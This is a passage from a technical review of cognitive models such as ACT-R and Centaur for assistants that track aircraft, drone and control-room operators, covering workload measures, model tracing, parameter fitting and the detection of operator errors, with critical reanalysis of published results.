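Physiological measures can reveal effort that doesn't show on the screen, but they don't identify its cause. With the easy colour display, two of Marshall and Bartels's participants fell asleep and others looked bored. The pupil index still registered bursts of activity, often while people were looking at the middle of the radar, where little of importance happened. An assistant that relied on this index might treat a daydreaming operator as busy.

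Brain recordings have produced mixed results. Held and colleagues describe earlier simulator studies that measured drivers' brain activity with near-infrared light. The researchers could estimate memory load well from the recordings, but they could classify lane width accurately only when they compared drives with the same memory load. This suggested that the two demands interact in the brain. The recordings couldn't show what caused the interaction, and the two driver models were an attempt to find out. In another study, which Marshall and Bartels cite, ACT-R's workload predictions rose and fell with blood flow at the front of the brain while people classified sounds, although individuals' responses varied widely.

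Combining the measures moment by moment is difficult. Marshall and Bartels divided each scenario into five-second intervals and found no consistent relationship between the model and the pupil index. When several requests were waiting, they couldn't tell which one a person was thinking about, so the model may have been working on a different one. The two measures agreed better in scenarios that people rated as easier, probably because there was often only one thing to do. An assistant's estimates would therefore be least reliable when the operator was busiest.

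The intervals also show that the average rose with time pressure because the ACT-R model spent less time at its minimum workload. It was above that level in just under half of the intervals at low pressure and in 70% at high pressure. Peaks were no more intense in the fast scenarios than in the slow ones, and they made up no larger a share of the intervals with measurable effort. An assistant that monitored only peaks would therefore miss an operator who was wearing down for lack of breaks.

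### What the ratings measure

The questionnaire may partly explain the poor match with individual ratings. After the original AMBR experiment, an expert panel objected that the NASA-TLX relies on people being aware of their own workload and able to judge it. People also fill it in at the end, when they may have forgotten a stressful few minutes near the beginning. Some of its scales are confusing, and others hardly apply to clicking on aircraft.

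Marshall and Bartels go further and argue that people were rating whether their effort was enough to meet the demand, not the effort itself. They divided each person's average number of waiting requests by the pupil index. This ratio correlated with the NASA-TLX at 0.36, 0.63 and 0.82 for the three levels of time pressure, much higher than the pupil index alone. People whose pupil index stayed low while requests piled up rated the task as harder than people who worked intensely and kept up. The idea is plausible, but they devised the ratio after the simpler comparison had failed, so it needs testing on new people.

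EPIC-Soar sometimes gave a low workload score to a run with many penalties. To explain this, Rosbe and colleagues cite an older argument that people's workload ratings depend more on what they know about a task than on how it went. They were unsure whether the low scores came from a fault in their formula or realistically reflected human judgement, and it is hard to see how they could have found out without an agreed definition of workload.

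An assistant may be able to avoid the problem by predicting errors directly. Lebiere's simulated controller misses deadlines because memory, attention and mouse clicks all take time, and the workload score has no effect on what it does. It is also much easier to check whether a real controller misses the same deadlines than to check how hard the controller is working. Felt workload would still matter if it changed what people did next. Lebiere mentions anecdotal evidence that people adjust their strategy when they feel overloaded, and the model has no rule for that. It might correctly predict that a controller can't answer every request in time, but be wrong about which ones the controller decides to leave.

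## Following one operator and predicting the next action

An assistant has to follow a controller from one action to the next to find out which requests the controller has decided to leave. The usual method is model tracing, which matches a person's actions to the steps of a running model and infers from the match what the person has in mind. Model tracing has long been used in tutoring software, but with operators, researchers have mostly tested its parts separately, on recordings or simulated data.

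### How model tracing works

An assistant that traces an operator repeats five steps:

1. Give many copies of the operator model the same screen and events that the operator has.
2. Run each copy until it produces its next visible action, and record the action and its timing.
3. When the operator acts, keep the copies that did the same thing at about the same time, or give them more weight.
4. Correct the hidden state of those copies. If the operator has just looked at the fuel gauge, for example, put the reading in their visual buffers.
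5. Run these copies onward. Their next actions are the forecast, and their buffers are the estimate of what the operator has in mind.

The copies can follow different strategies or have different parameter values. If 30% of them match each action, only 8 of 1,000 are left after four actions. The program therefore duplicates the copies that match, and ACT-R's noise soon makes the duplicates behave differently. If no copy matches, the assistant has lost track of the operator.

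John Anderson's group developed model tracing in the 1980s for computer tutors that taught subjects such as programming and geometry. Each tutor had production rules for correct steps and for common mistakes. When a student entered a step, the tutor looked for a rule that could have produced it. The student carried on if the rule was correct and got a hint about the mistake if it was faulty.

In 1994 Albert Corbett and Anderson described a companion method, knowledge tracing, which estimates whether a student has learned each rule. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a student knows a rule. Students who know it slip 10% of the time, and students who don't still guess correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability that the student knows the rule is

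(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

After a wrong answer, the estimate is 0.11. The tutor then raises it a little, because the student may have learned from the attempt.

A tutoring program has an easier task than an operator's assistant would. The program sets the problem, so it starts with the student's goal, and the student has to enter the steps one by one. A wrong inference usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary hint.

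### Telling two strategies apart

The same arithmetic can estimate which strategy an operator is using. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Big Data Models with Small Data* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2020) models two ways of sending a simulated drone to a new target. A planner finds a drone that needs redirecting, keeps it in mind while choosing a target, and then clicks on the drone and the target. An opportunist clicks on the drone first and then looks for a target.

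After each action, the assistant updates its belief that the operator is planning:

new belief = (old belief × P) / (old belief × P + (1 − old belief) × Q)

P is the probability of the action if the operator is planning, and Q is its probability if the operator is being opportunistic. Both come from running the two models many times. With invented probabilities, a short sequence might go like this:

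| What the operator does | P | Q | Belief in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.50 |
| Looks at target 2 before selecting a drone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Clicks on drone 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Looks straight back at target 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Looks at three other targets | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The forecast is a weighted average of the two models' predictions. Suppose that after the operator looks back at target 2, the planning model gives an 80% chance that the operator will choose that target and the opportunistic model gives 30%. The combined forecast is 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.74.

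Without an eye tracker, the assistant would register only the click on drone 4, which is equally likely under both strategies, so the belief would stay at 0.50. The time before the next click might help distinguish the strategies, since a planner has already chosen its target and should click on it sooner.

People also change strategy. Trafton and colleagues note that most people begin by planning and later act opportunistically, sometimes switching often. Suppose the operator makes ten moves that are each three times as likely under planning as under opportunism. If the assistant assumes that strategies never change, the odds in favour of planning rise from even to 59,049 to 1, and it would take ten equally strong moves the other way to reverse that. If it allows a 10% chance of a switch before each move, the probability of planning levels off at about 0.95, and two equally strong contrary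 moves lower it to 0.37.

### Few actions and many strategies

Supervisors may watch for minutes without touching anything, and the assistant can learn almost nothing from a log of clicks during that time. Marshall and Bartels found that even a busy operator's clicks can be ambiguous when several requests are waiting at once.

Eye movements fill some of the gaps, and brain signals might fill others. But eye trackers make errors, and people can notice an object without looking directly at it. They also look at things for reasons unrelated to their next action.

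The number of plausible strategies is another difficulty. Swan, Fisher and colleagues built 17 versions of one simulated pilot in *Exploring Multitasking Strategies in an ACT-R model of a Complex Piloting Task*. The pilot had to watch lights and gauges, keep a drifting marker centred with a joystick, answer radio calls and control the fluid levels in two tanks. Every version used the same rules for these jobs, but they differed in how the pilot chose the next one. Some scanned the screen clockwise, some reacted to whatever caught the eye, and others scanned but allowed certain events to interrupt.

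The best of the 17 versions scanned clockwise but let warning lights and tank levels interrupt the scan. Its average error, as a share of the human scores, was 5.4%, compared with 17% for scanning alone and 37% for reacting alone. Swan and colleagues chose and tested this version on the same 16 people's averages, so the 5.4% probably understates its error on other people. A good fit to averages also doesn't show that any one of the 16 worked that way. In a live trace, all the versions that scan would press the same key when a light failed, so the assistant would have to tell them apart by small differences in timing and gaze.

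Dickison and Taatgen, in *ACT-R Models of Cognitive Control in the Abstract Decision Making Task*, had more success with a simpler task. People sorted objects into bins by size, colour and shape, but had to type a query to find out each property. Bins that accepted several kinds of object were worth fewer points. One ACT-R model worked through the possible bins before choosing one. The other chose between querying and guessing according to which had worked better before.

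Dickison and Taatgen built the models using 41 people, then applied them unchanged to 53 others. They used the easier games to assign each new person to a model, checking whether the person picked the most valuable bin and asked more questions when the bins became less specific. In harder games that the original 41 had never played, the models predicted the direction of the differences between people assigned to different models, but exaggerated the gap in the number of questions. An assistant could use an operator's routine work to choose a model for a less familiar situation. But the study predicted group averages, and following one operator requires predicting individual choices.

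### Fitting the model while the person works

Two operators with the same strategy can differ in memory, speed and tiredness, so the assistant also has to estimate the model's parameters. The usual method is to guess values, run the simulation thousands of times, compare the results with the operator's behaviour and repeat with new values. This is too slow to do after every action.

In *Efficient Parameter Estimation of Cognitive Models for Real-Time Performance Monitoring* (2016), Fisher, Walsh and colleagues simulated 150,000 combinations of parameter values, with 64,000 trials for each, and stored the results in a table. This slow step is finished before the job starts, so when a person's data arrive, the program only has to find the combination whose stored predictions fit best.

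The task was a standard test of alertness in which a person waits between 2 and 10 seconds for a signal and then responds as fast as possible. The ACT-R model has three rules: wait, attend and respond. A rule fires only if its utility exceeds a threshold, and when none does, the simulated person lapses briefly. The gap between utility and threshold shrinks with fatigue, so it is the most useful number to track. Fisher and colleagues took their range of values from rested people and from people who had gone 72 hours without sleep.

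Building the table took about 35 hours on four desktop computers with 16 cores each. Looking up a fit then took 1.32 seconds on average, compared with 49.17 seconds for a conventional search called the simplex method. To test accuracy, the researchers simulated 100 people with known parameters, gave each method 50 trials per person, and correlated its estimates with the true values:

| Parameter | Table | Simplex search |
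|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Threshold | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fall in utility after a lapse | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Time per cycle | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Utility minus threshold | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The table was therefore much faster with little or no loss of accuracy, although its estimates of utility and threshold were slightly more biased. Because the model itself generated the test data, the test could show only that the method finds the right parameters when the model is right. The method would still assign a fatigue score to a real person who was slow because of boredom or a sore finger.

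Fisher and colleagues expect the method to scale to more complex models, since the lookup takes the same time however slow the simulation is. But the time needed to build the table grows quickly with the number of parameters. With four parameters, 150,000 combinations is equivalent to about 20 values of each. Six parameters, a typical number for an ACT-R study, would need 58 million combinations at the same resolution, which would take about a year and a half on the same computers. Newer machines and a careful choice of combinations would reduce that time. Van der Velde's mathematical shortcut for memory parameters also avoids trying every combination.

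Gathering the data takes time too. Fifty trials of the alertness test take about five minutes, but an operator who acts once a minute would need 50 minutes to give as many responses. An assistant could make its estimates more stable by including data from earlier sessions, but Fisher and colleagues warn that this may make it slower to detect new fatigue.

### A network trained on simulated operators

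Running the simulations in advance can also make up for a shortage of human data. That was the purpose of Trafton and colleagues' drone study, one of the few to use a cognitive architecture to predict an operator's individual actions.

Ten trained volunteers each supervised five drones flying towards five targets. The map also had 18 danger zones, one of which moved every four seconds. From the eye-tracking and mouse records, the researchers extracted 200 occasions on which someone gave a drone a new target, along with the looks and clicks leading up to it. Extracting them took at least 80 hours, or 24 minutes each. The researchers estimated that deep neural networks typically need about 1,000 examples of each outcome.

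So they wrote the planner and the opportunist as models in ACT-R/E, the version of ACT-R with a body, and ran each one 20,000 times. Each run produced a list of looks and clicks in the same format as the human records. They then trained a neural network to predict from such a list which target the operator would click on.

All the tests used people's real choices. Trafton and colleagues compared the network with four simpler methods:

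| Method | Correct target |
|---|---|
| Choose the target the person looked at most | 23% |
| Choose the last target the person looked at | 30% |
| Train the same network on the human records only | 40% |
| Use naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 55% |

With five targets on the map, random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, so counting the operator's looks hardly helped. Networks trained on either simulated strategy did better than the network trained on human records, and the opportunist's data were much more useful than the planner's. Training on a mix of the two strategies worked better still and also beat naive Bayes. Adding the human records to the mix improved accuracy slightly, but the gain was only marginally significant. Trafton and colleagues show the networks' scores in a bar chart without exact figures.

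The evidence that mixing strategies helps is persuasive because the total amount of simulated data stayed the same. The network gained from variety, which supports the idea that people use both strategies. It is harder to judge how much the architecture added over ordinary statistics. Naive Bayes beat the network trained on human records by 15 percentage points, so a deep network was a poor choice for so few examples. Training naive Bayes on the simulated records as well would have given a fairer comparison. With 200 test cases, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about seven points.

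The network predicted only one type of action, the choice of a drone's new target. The researchers had already picked out the moments when someone was redirecting a drone, so the network did not have to recognise when this was about to happen. A live assistant would also have to consider whether the operator was about to inspect a target, move a waypoint or do nothing. Trafton and colleagues planned to model more of the job and to use the forecasts for mild help, such as highlighting the object the operator seems to be looking for. Mistakes in this kind of help would matter less than mistakes in a handoff.

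Their method could also estimate hidden states, such as a person's goals. An eye tracker records that someone looked at target 2 but not why, whereas the simulation also records the goal behind each look. A network could learn from the simulated data to infer goals from looks, although researchers would still need a way to check the inferred goals against those of real people.

### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model on enough human behaviour that nobody has to write the strategies by hand. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025, *Nature*) introduced the best-known attempt, Centaur. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text.

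Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. A typical entry gives the instructions and then a trial-by-trial record of the person's whole session, such as which of two slot machines they chose and how many points they won. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the person's responses. It kept Llama's original parameters fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones.

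Binz and colleagues scored each model by the probability it had given to what the person really did. The table converts their average scores to typical probabilities (geometric means):

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |

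Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. It also beat Llama on logic problems, which the researchers had kept out of Centaur's training data. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it.

The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices. For the new tasks, the cognitive models' parameters came from the most similar familiar experiment. Modellers usually fit such models to individuals, and an assistant that fitted an ACT-R model to its operator would give the architecture a better chance than this comparison did.

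### What the critics found

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still not behave like a person when it runs alone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two slot machines, where one pays better for 50 trials and then the other does. A model that always repeats the person's last choice will be right most of the time, because people mostly stay with the same machine, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

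When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. It also did worse than a specialised model at predicting and simulating behaviour on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. In a task that was in its training data, it failed to reproduce people's shift from exploring two machines to exploiting the better one. By contrast, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on this task (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The teams used different measures, which may account for part of the disagreement.

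How much this criticism matters for an assistant depends on how far ahead it needs to look. To guess the next click, it can start from what the operator has actually done, which is the setting where Centaur does best. But if it needs to predict the next two minutes after a pilot misses an alert, it needs a model that can keep behaving like a pilot without being corrected.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its task instructions. On the four tasks where it had done best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still outperformed those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as how often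 people repeat an answer, instead of understanding the task.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it used the context. In the misleading version, the person's recorded answers plainly aren't all J, so a good forecaster should give the instruction little weight. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, as saying that the result doesn't refute the wider programme but does "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science when it published the article.

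The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to use such a model with operators. When an airline changes a procedure, pilots should change their behaviour at once, but a model that relies on past patterns would keep predicting the old behaviour. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and a newer language model might use the instructions better.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) objects that nothing in Centaur imposes basic human limits. Critics report that it recalled more digits than people can and reacted faster than any human (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*). Lacking such limits is a serious fault in an operator model. Unlike the ACT-R pilot who forgot a clearance, Centaur has the whole record in its input, so it would predict forgetting only if it had learned when people forget.

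Some critics dispute whether Centaur simulates people at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental mechanisms. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same thing in all 160 experiments, reading the start of a story about a participant and predicting how it continues. This dispute matters much less for an assistant than for a theory of the mind, because reading the log of a shift and predicting the next entry is roughly what the assistant needs to do.

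### From experiments to control rooms

No published study appears to have tested Centaur on the actions of working operators, and there are good reasons to doubt that its success would carry over. Most of the experiments in its training data, Psych-101, study learning and decision-making in turns. In a control room, several readings can change while a person is thinking, and the right action is often to wait. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 favours experiments that can be put into words. The dataset also has little information about how participants differ, and most of them were new to their task, while an operator may have years of practice.

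Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, recommend using Centaur where mistakes are not critical and avoiding it in transport, the military and the electricity grid. That rules out most of the jobs for which people build operator models. Several of these critics, including Lebiere, Ritter and Stocco, have spent years working on ACT-R, so they have a stake in the argument. But they correctly point out that Centaur was not compared with any model built in a cognitive architecture, and that the comparison left out eye-tracking data and more complex tasks. They also note that Centaur, which produces response times by predicting the next piece of text, has no account of how long a mental step takes.

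Researchers have begun to apply such models to more skilled work, such as understanding computer code (*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, 2026). This is closer to an operator's job than choosing slot machines, but code does not change while someone reads it. A more direct test would be to write out Trafton and colleagues' 200 drone records as text and see whether a model like Centaur could beat 55%.

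*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained much smaller language models in a similar way and tested them on new experiments. On a task that requires planning two steps ahead, a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave people's choices a typical probability of 77%, compared with 63% for Centaur, which has 70 billion. The two tied on a choice between gambles, and Centaur was slightly better on two other decision tasks. A model that small could run on equipment inside a cockpit or control room, without a connection to a data centre.

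### Combining learned models with architectures

Centaur can also help improve models that people can understand. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the data, which was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this explanation into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the new model didn't. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority.

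Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules improved the formal model's fit from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about level with Centaur's 72.5. An ACT-R modeller could use the same procedure to find rules missing from an operator model. The procedure would require a learned model that already predicted operators well, and most jobs don't have one.

Systems that use language models to write production rules, such as NL2CA and NL2GenSym, could add a new candidate model during the shift if the operator did something that none of the existing candidates explained. Researchers have not yet tested either system on following an individual operator.

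A group at Carnegie Mellon University is combining machine learning with instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar past situations. In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues describe models of this kind that simulate how people's memories fade, to try to predict who will stay engaged with a public health programme. They have also extended ACT-R's declarative memory to hold large bodies of knowledge about a subject. They report that people in simulated rescues coordinated better with an AI partner that could infer their preferences. The article gives no figures for these results, and the assistant it describes, which would follow a person's mental state and adjust its advice, is still mainly an aim.

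In one plausible design for an operator's assistant, a language model would read the radio messages and procedures and suggest goals the operator might have. ACT-R would then predict how long each goal should take and what the operator might forget, and model tracing would weigh the goals against the operator's actions. However, a language model can generate a sensible reason for almost any click. If the assistant added every such reason to its list of possible goals, one of them would almost always match, and the assistant would rarely detect a mistake.

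## Detecting anomalies by comparing expected and observed behaviour

To detect a mistake, an assistant needs an expectation of what the operator should do. This usually comes from a normative model, an operator model that does the task as the procedure requires. An anomaly is any departure from that model, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. A pilot who leaves a checklist unfinished may have forgotten it, or may have noticed something the model doesn't include. So far, researchers have been better at detecting anomalies than at explaining them.

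### From prediction to flag

The normative pilot that Klaproth and colleagues built in ACT-R handles a fuel pump failure in five steps:

1. It hears the alert and starts counting the seconds.
2. It looks at the warning display and reads the message.
3. It calls up the checklist and stores the first item, switching off the right main pump, in its problem state.
4. It goes through the motions of pressing the button and works through the rest of the checklist, without changing anything in the aircraft.
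5. When the count reaches 25 seconds, it checks whether the real pilot has switched off the pump.

If the pump is still on, the program records a mismatch. Every alert and message had the same 25-second limit. A shorter limit would reveal a missed alert sooner, but it would also flag more pilots who were merely slow.

An assistant could set a time limit for each action by running a cognitive model of the pilot many times. If 990 of 1,000 simulated pilots switch off a pump within 14 seconds, a real pilot who takes longer is unusual. The assistant could also use these runs to flag unusual actions, such as those that fewer than 1% of simulated pilots take. Both checks work only if the simulated pilots vary as much as real ones.

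ATIM, the model of nuclear control room work, typically mispredicted average step times by about three seconds, which is too inaccurate for setting tight limits on how long a step should take. If its errors followed a bell curve, an assistant would have to wait about 6.5 seconds past the predicted time to avoid flagging more than 5% of normal steps. It would need to wait even longer when monitoring one operator, because a single person's time on one occasion varies more than an average does. Xiao and colleagues built ATIM for reliability analysis, which compares the time an action needs with the time available before it is too late. An assistant could make the same comparison and flag a slow operator only when a deadline is near.

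The mismatch can also lie in what the operator knows. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, describe a system that uses an eye tracker to record the last value a pilot saw on each instrument. It then compares that value with the current one:

D = 1 − exp(−|current value − last value seen| / c)

D runs from 0 to 1, and c is the size of a change that matters for the task. For airspeed, c was 30 knots, so if the speed rises from 300 to 330 knots while the pilot is looking elsewhere, D reaches 0.63. When D stays above 0.6 for a few seconds, a computer voice names the neglected instrument.

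Ten pilots flew a simulator without these alerts and then with them, while gusts kept pushing the aircraft off its target speed and altitude. The alerts reduced the number of very long lapses. The average time to notice a new message fell from 7.9 to 3.2 seconds, mainly because the worst delays disappeared. Speed errors also fell significantly, although practice may explain part of this because the flight with alerts always came second. Errors in following the route rose, but not significantly.

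Even so, most of the pilots thought they had done worse with the alerts. The system sometimes gave a spoken alert when the aircraft was exactly where it should be, because it checked what the pilot had seen but not whether anything was wrong. It also had no model of memory, so it assumed that a pilot who had seen a value still knew it until the value changed. ACT-R's activation equation could model forgetting, but someone would have to show that this improved the alerts.

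### Four explanations for a mismatch

Suppose a controller clears a pilot to a new altitude, and 25 seconds later the altitude setting hasn't changed. There are four kinds of explanation, and different evidence supports each:

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error | The pilot missed the message | The pilot never looked at the altitude setting, and acts at once when reminded |
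| Legitimate strategy | The pilot is finishing an urgent checklist first | The pilot still reaches the altitude in time, and works the same way on other flights |
| Machine fault | The pilot turned the dial but the panel didn't register it | An independent sensor disagrees with the panel |
| Wrong model | The modeller allowed too little time for this step | Many competent pilots depart from the model at the same point |

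None of this evidence is conclusive. A bad habit also recurs on every flight, and many pilots can share a misunderstanding. Some of the evidence comes too late, since it may take minutes to find out whether an unusual plan has worked.

Unusual human behaviour can be a sign of a machine fault. In *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025) recorded the eye movements of 26 people solving tangram puzzles with a robot. They trained software to detect from gaze whether the robot was working normally, had carried out a move badly or had made a bad decision. An assistant that assumed the machine was working would probably interpret the same eye movements as signs of a distracted operator.

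A safer design would diagnose the machine separately. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant for nuclear control rooms in which a neural network identifies faults from 33 plant measurements. An ACT-R "cognitive twin" simulates the operator to predict how long the work will take and where confusion might arise. If the network has found a fault, the assistant has reason to treat an unexpected action as a possible response to it. But the diagnosis also determines which procedure the assistant expects the operator to follow. If the network identified the wrong fault, an operator who had diagnosed the plant correctly would appear to be making repeated mistakes.

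Records from several sessions can help separate personal habits from faults in the model. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (2025) describes software that sorts pilots' errors by procedure and phase of flight. One skilled pilot's error rate on a procedure fell from over 70% to zero on the second attempt. Errors then appeared on another procedure, around the change from preflight checks to flight. One pilot's record can't show whether the pilot caused these later errors. If most pilots made errors at that point, the procedure or the software's version of it would be the more likely cause.

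Faults in an operator model can also spread to systems that learn from it. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) proposes running simulated operators and condensing their behaviour into a small finite-state model, which lists the situations that can arise and the operator behaviour to expect in each. Such a model would be easier to check than a full architecture, but if the simulated operators never use a sensible shortcut, the condensed model won't include it either.

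### Using brain signals to explain missed alerts

Klaproth and colleagues added electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to try to find out why pilots hadn't responded. They recruited 24 aircrew, mostly military pilots, with an average of 3,230 flying hours. Each flew alone in a simulated business jet from Ingolstadt-Manching to Kassel in Germany. The autopilot was on, but the pilots had to adjust the thrust by hand, follow recorded instructions from air traffic control and deal with a series of failures. A fuel pump failed after four minutes, and an engine caught fire after nearly seventeen.

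Before the flight, each person listened to a stream of tones and counted the rare ones at a particular pitch. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the brain's response to these target tones from its response to the common tones. It was right 86% of the time on average. For three people it didn't perform significantly better than chance, partly because of technical problems, so the researchers analysed the other 21.

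They then applied the classifier to the pilot's brain responses to sounds during the flight. It scored each response from 1 to 2, and they took a score below 1.5 to mean that the brain had treated the sound as irrelevant.

The main analysis covered ten events per pilot: eight messages from air traffic control and two alerts. The normative ACT-R model assumed that the pilot would always respond correctly within 25 seconds, so its accuracy of 72% was just the pilots' success rate. A list of required settings and a timer would have scored the same without simulating memory or attention.

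The second model also used the EEG. When a pilot failed to respond correctly, the model checked whether the pilot's brain response had looked irrelevant. If it had, the researchers counted the failure as explained and scored the model as correct. This raised accuracy to 87%, a statistically significant improvement.

The published counts don't quite agree. The paper reports 162 correct events out of 210 (77%) for the normative model, which leaves 48 failures. But it also reports 58 unexplained events, 22 with no response and 36 with a wrong one. That implies 152 correct events (72%), which matches the headline figure. The model with EEG got 182 correct, so if the count of 152 is right, adding EEG accounted for 30 of the 58 failures.

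### What a coin toss would have scored

The scoring rule makes the 15-point gain much less impressive. The program used the EEG only after a failure, so the signal could turn a wrong prediction into a correct one but never the reverse. If q is the share of failures that the signal labels irrelevant, then

accuracy = (152 + 58q) / 210

Using a coin toss to decide which failures to excuse would excuse about half of them, or 29, and give a score of 86%. Using the EEG excused 30. A broken classifier that labelled every sound irrelevant would give a score of 100%.

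The conclusion is the same if the other count is right. With 162 correct events and 48 failures, using the EEG excused 20 failures, while flipping a coin for each would have excused about 24. The significance test doesn't change this, because it shows only that the second model scored higher than the first, a result that coin flips would almost certainly have produced too.

A fair test would compare the EEG after failures with the EEG after correct responses. If the classifier labelled about half of the sounds irrelevant after failures but only 10% after correct responses, its output would be useful to the assistant. The paper doesn't report the percentage after correct responses.

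The paper does report a related test, which found no significant link between the EEG label and whether the pilot had done nothing or done the wrong thing (p = 0.31). If the label identified unheard messages, it should have been more common when pilots did nothing. Pilots gave no response in only 22 events, so at least eight of the 30 failures labelled as unheard messages involved a wrong response. Pilots who responded wrongly, for example by entering the wrong altitude, had presumably heard at least part of the message.

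*ACT-R model for cognitive assistance in handling flight deck alerts* (Klaproth, Halbrügge and Russwinkel, 2019) reported a larger gain in an earlier analysis. The flights appear to be the same, since the participants' average age and flying hours are identical. The earlier analysis scored only the pilot's first reaction to each of 225 sounds. Pilots reacted properly to 163, and EEG data accounted for 50 of the other 62, which raised accuracy from 72% to 95%.

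The EEG model accounts for 81% of failures, well above the 50% expected by chance, but a classifier that labelled 81% of all sounds irrelevant at random would account for as many. This paper doesn't report how often the model labels sounds irrelevant after successes either. It does acknowledge that the EEG model improves on the normative one "by design", and suggests comparing it with a human co-pilot who interprets the pilot's behaviour.

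The classifier may still be useful. Its 86% accuracy on laboratory tones is good evidence that it can detect whether someone is treating a simple sound as important. The evidence that it works on spoken messages in a busy cockpit is weaker, because the researchers had no independent record of which messages the pilots had failed to take in.

The analysis also took place after the flights, so it could not help the pilots. Klaproth and colleagues expect that the method could run live without major changes, although the classifier might need new training data before each flight.

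The scenario included one good opportunity to study machine faults, a false electrical alert that sounded four times and disappeared after five seconds each time. Ignoring it would soon have been reasonable, and a useful assistant would need to recognise that. The researchers excluded it from the comparison because it disappeared before anyone could respond.

### Robots that simulate a teammate's reasons

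An assistant can also look for the cause of a mismatch by changing the model until it does what the person did. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton used this method with ACT-R/E, the embodied version of ACT-R, in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*. In one scenario, a robot and a person have orders to patrol the south area next. New orders then send them west, but the person starts walking south. The robot simulates the person with different beliefs and finds that someone who still remembered the old orders would go south. It then reminds the person about the change.

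The strength of such an explanation depends on the alternatives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person has forgotten the new orders. Someone who has forgotten them goes south 90% of the time, and someone who remembers them goes south 2% of the time for some other reason. The probability that forgetting is the cause is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.83

The other 17% covers reasons the modeller may not have thought of, such as a noise from the south. If the robot considered only the beliefs it could simulate, it would be certain that the person had forgotten.

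Trafton and colleagues report that 35 people watched videos of this robot and two simpler ones. One of the simpler robots pointed out every departure from its expectations, and the other followed the person without comment. Viewers rated the robots' intelligence on a seven-point scale, giving the robot with simulations 6.2, the correcting robot 5.0 and the follower 2.8. The ratings show that people like a robot that explains a departure sensibly, but not how often its explanations would be right, because an actor played the teammate and the scenarios contained only four unexpected acts.

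A live experiment with another ACT-R/E model comes closer to testing that. Researchers interrupted people who were telling a story to a robot. The model estimated whether each storyteller would remember where to resume, and if it predicted they wouldn't, the robot repeated the last thing they had said. The robot helped everyone who seemed to need it, with few false alarms. In a comparison group that received no help, the model would have identified over 70% of those who needed it, with no false alarms. These rates are very uncertain because each group had only 11 people, but this is one of the few live tests in which a memory model's predictions determined when to help.

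### Predicting a skipped final step

Some errors can be predicted. People often forget a step that comes after they have achieved their main goal, such as taking the original document out of a photocopier. Psychologists call this a postcompletion error. In January 2005, an American track crew finished work without returning a switch to its normal position. A freight train carrying chlorine then took the wrong track and hit a standing train, and nine people died.

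*A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) explains postcompletion errors with activation-based theories of memory, one of which was implemented in ACT-R. The main goal keeps its steps active in memory. Once the person achieves the goal, that support ends and the last step becomes less active. Looking at the relevant button can reactivate it.

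Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2008), in *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements*, had turned this idea into an equation. Without a small term for elapsed time, which the later live system left out, it is

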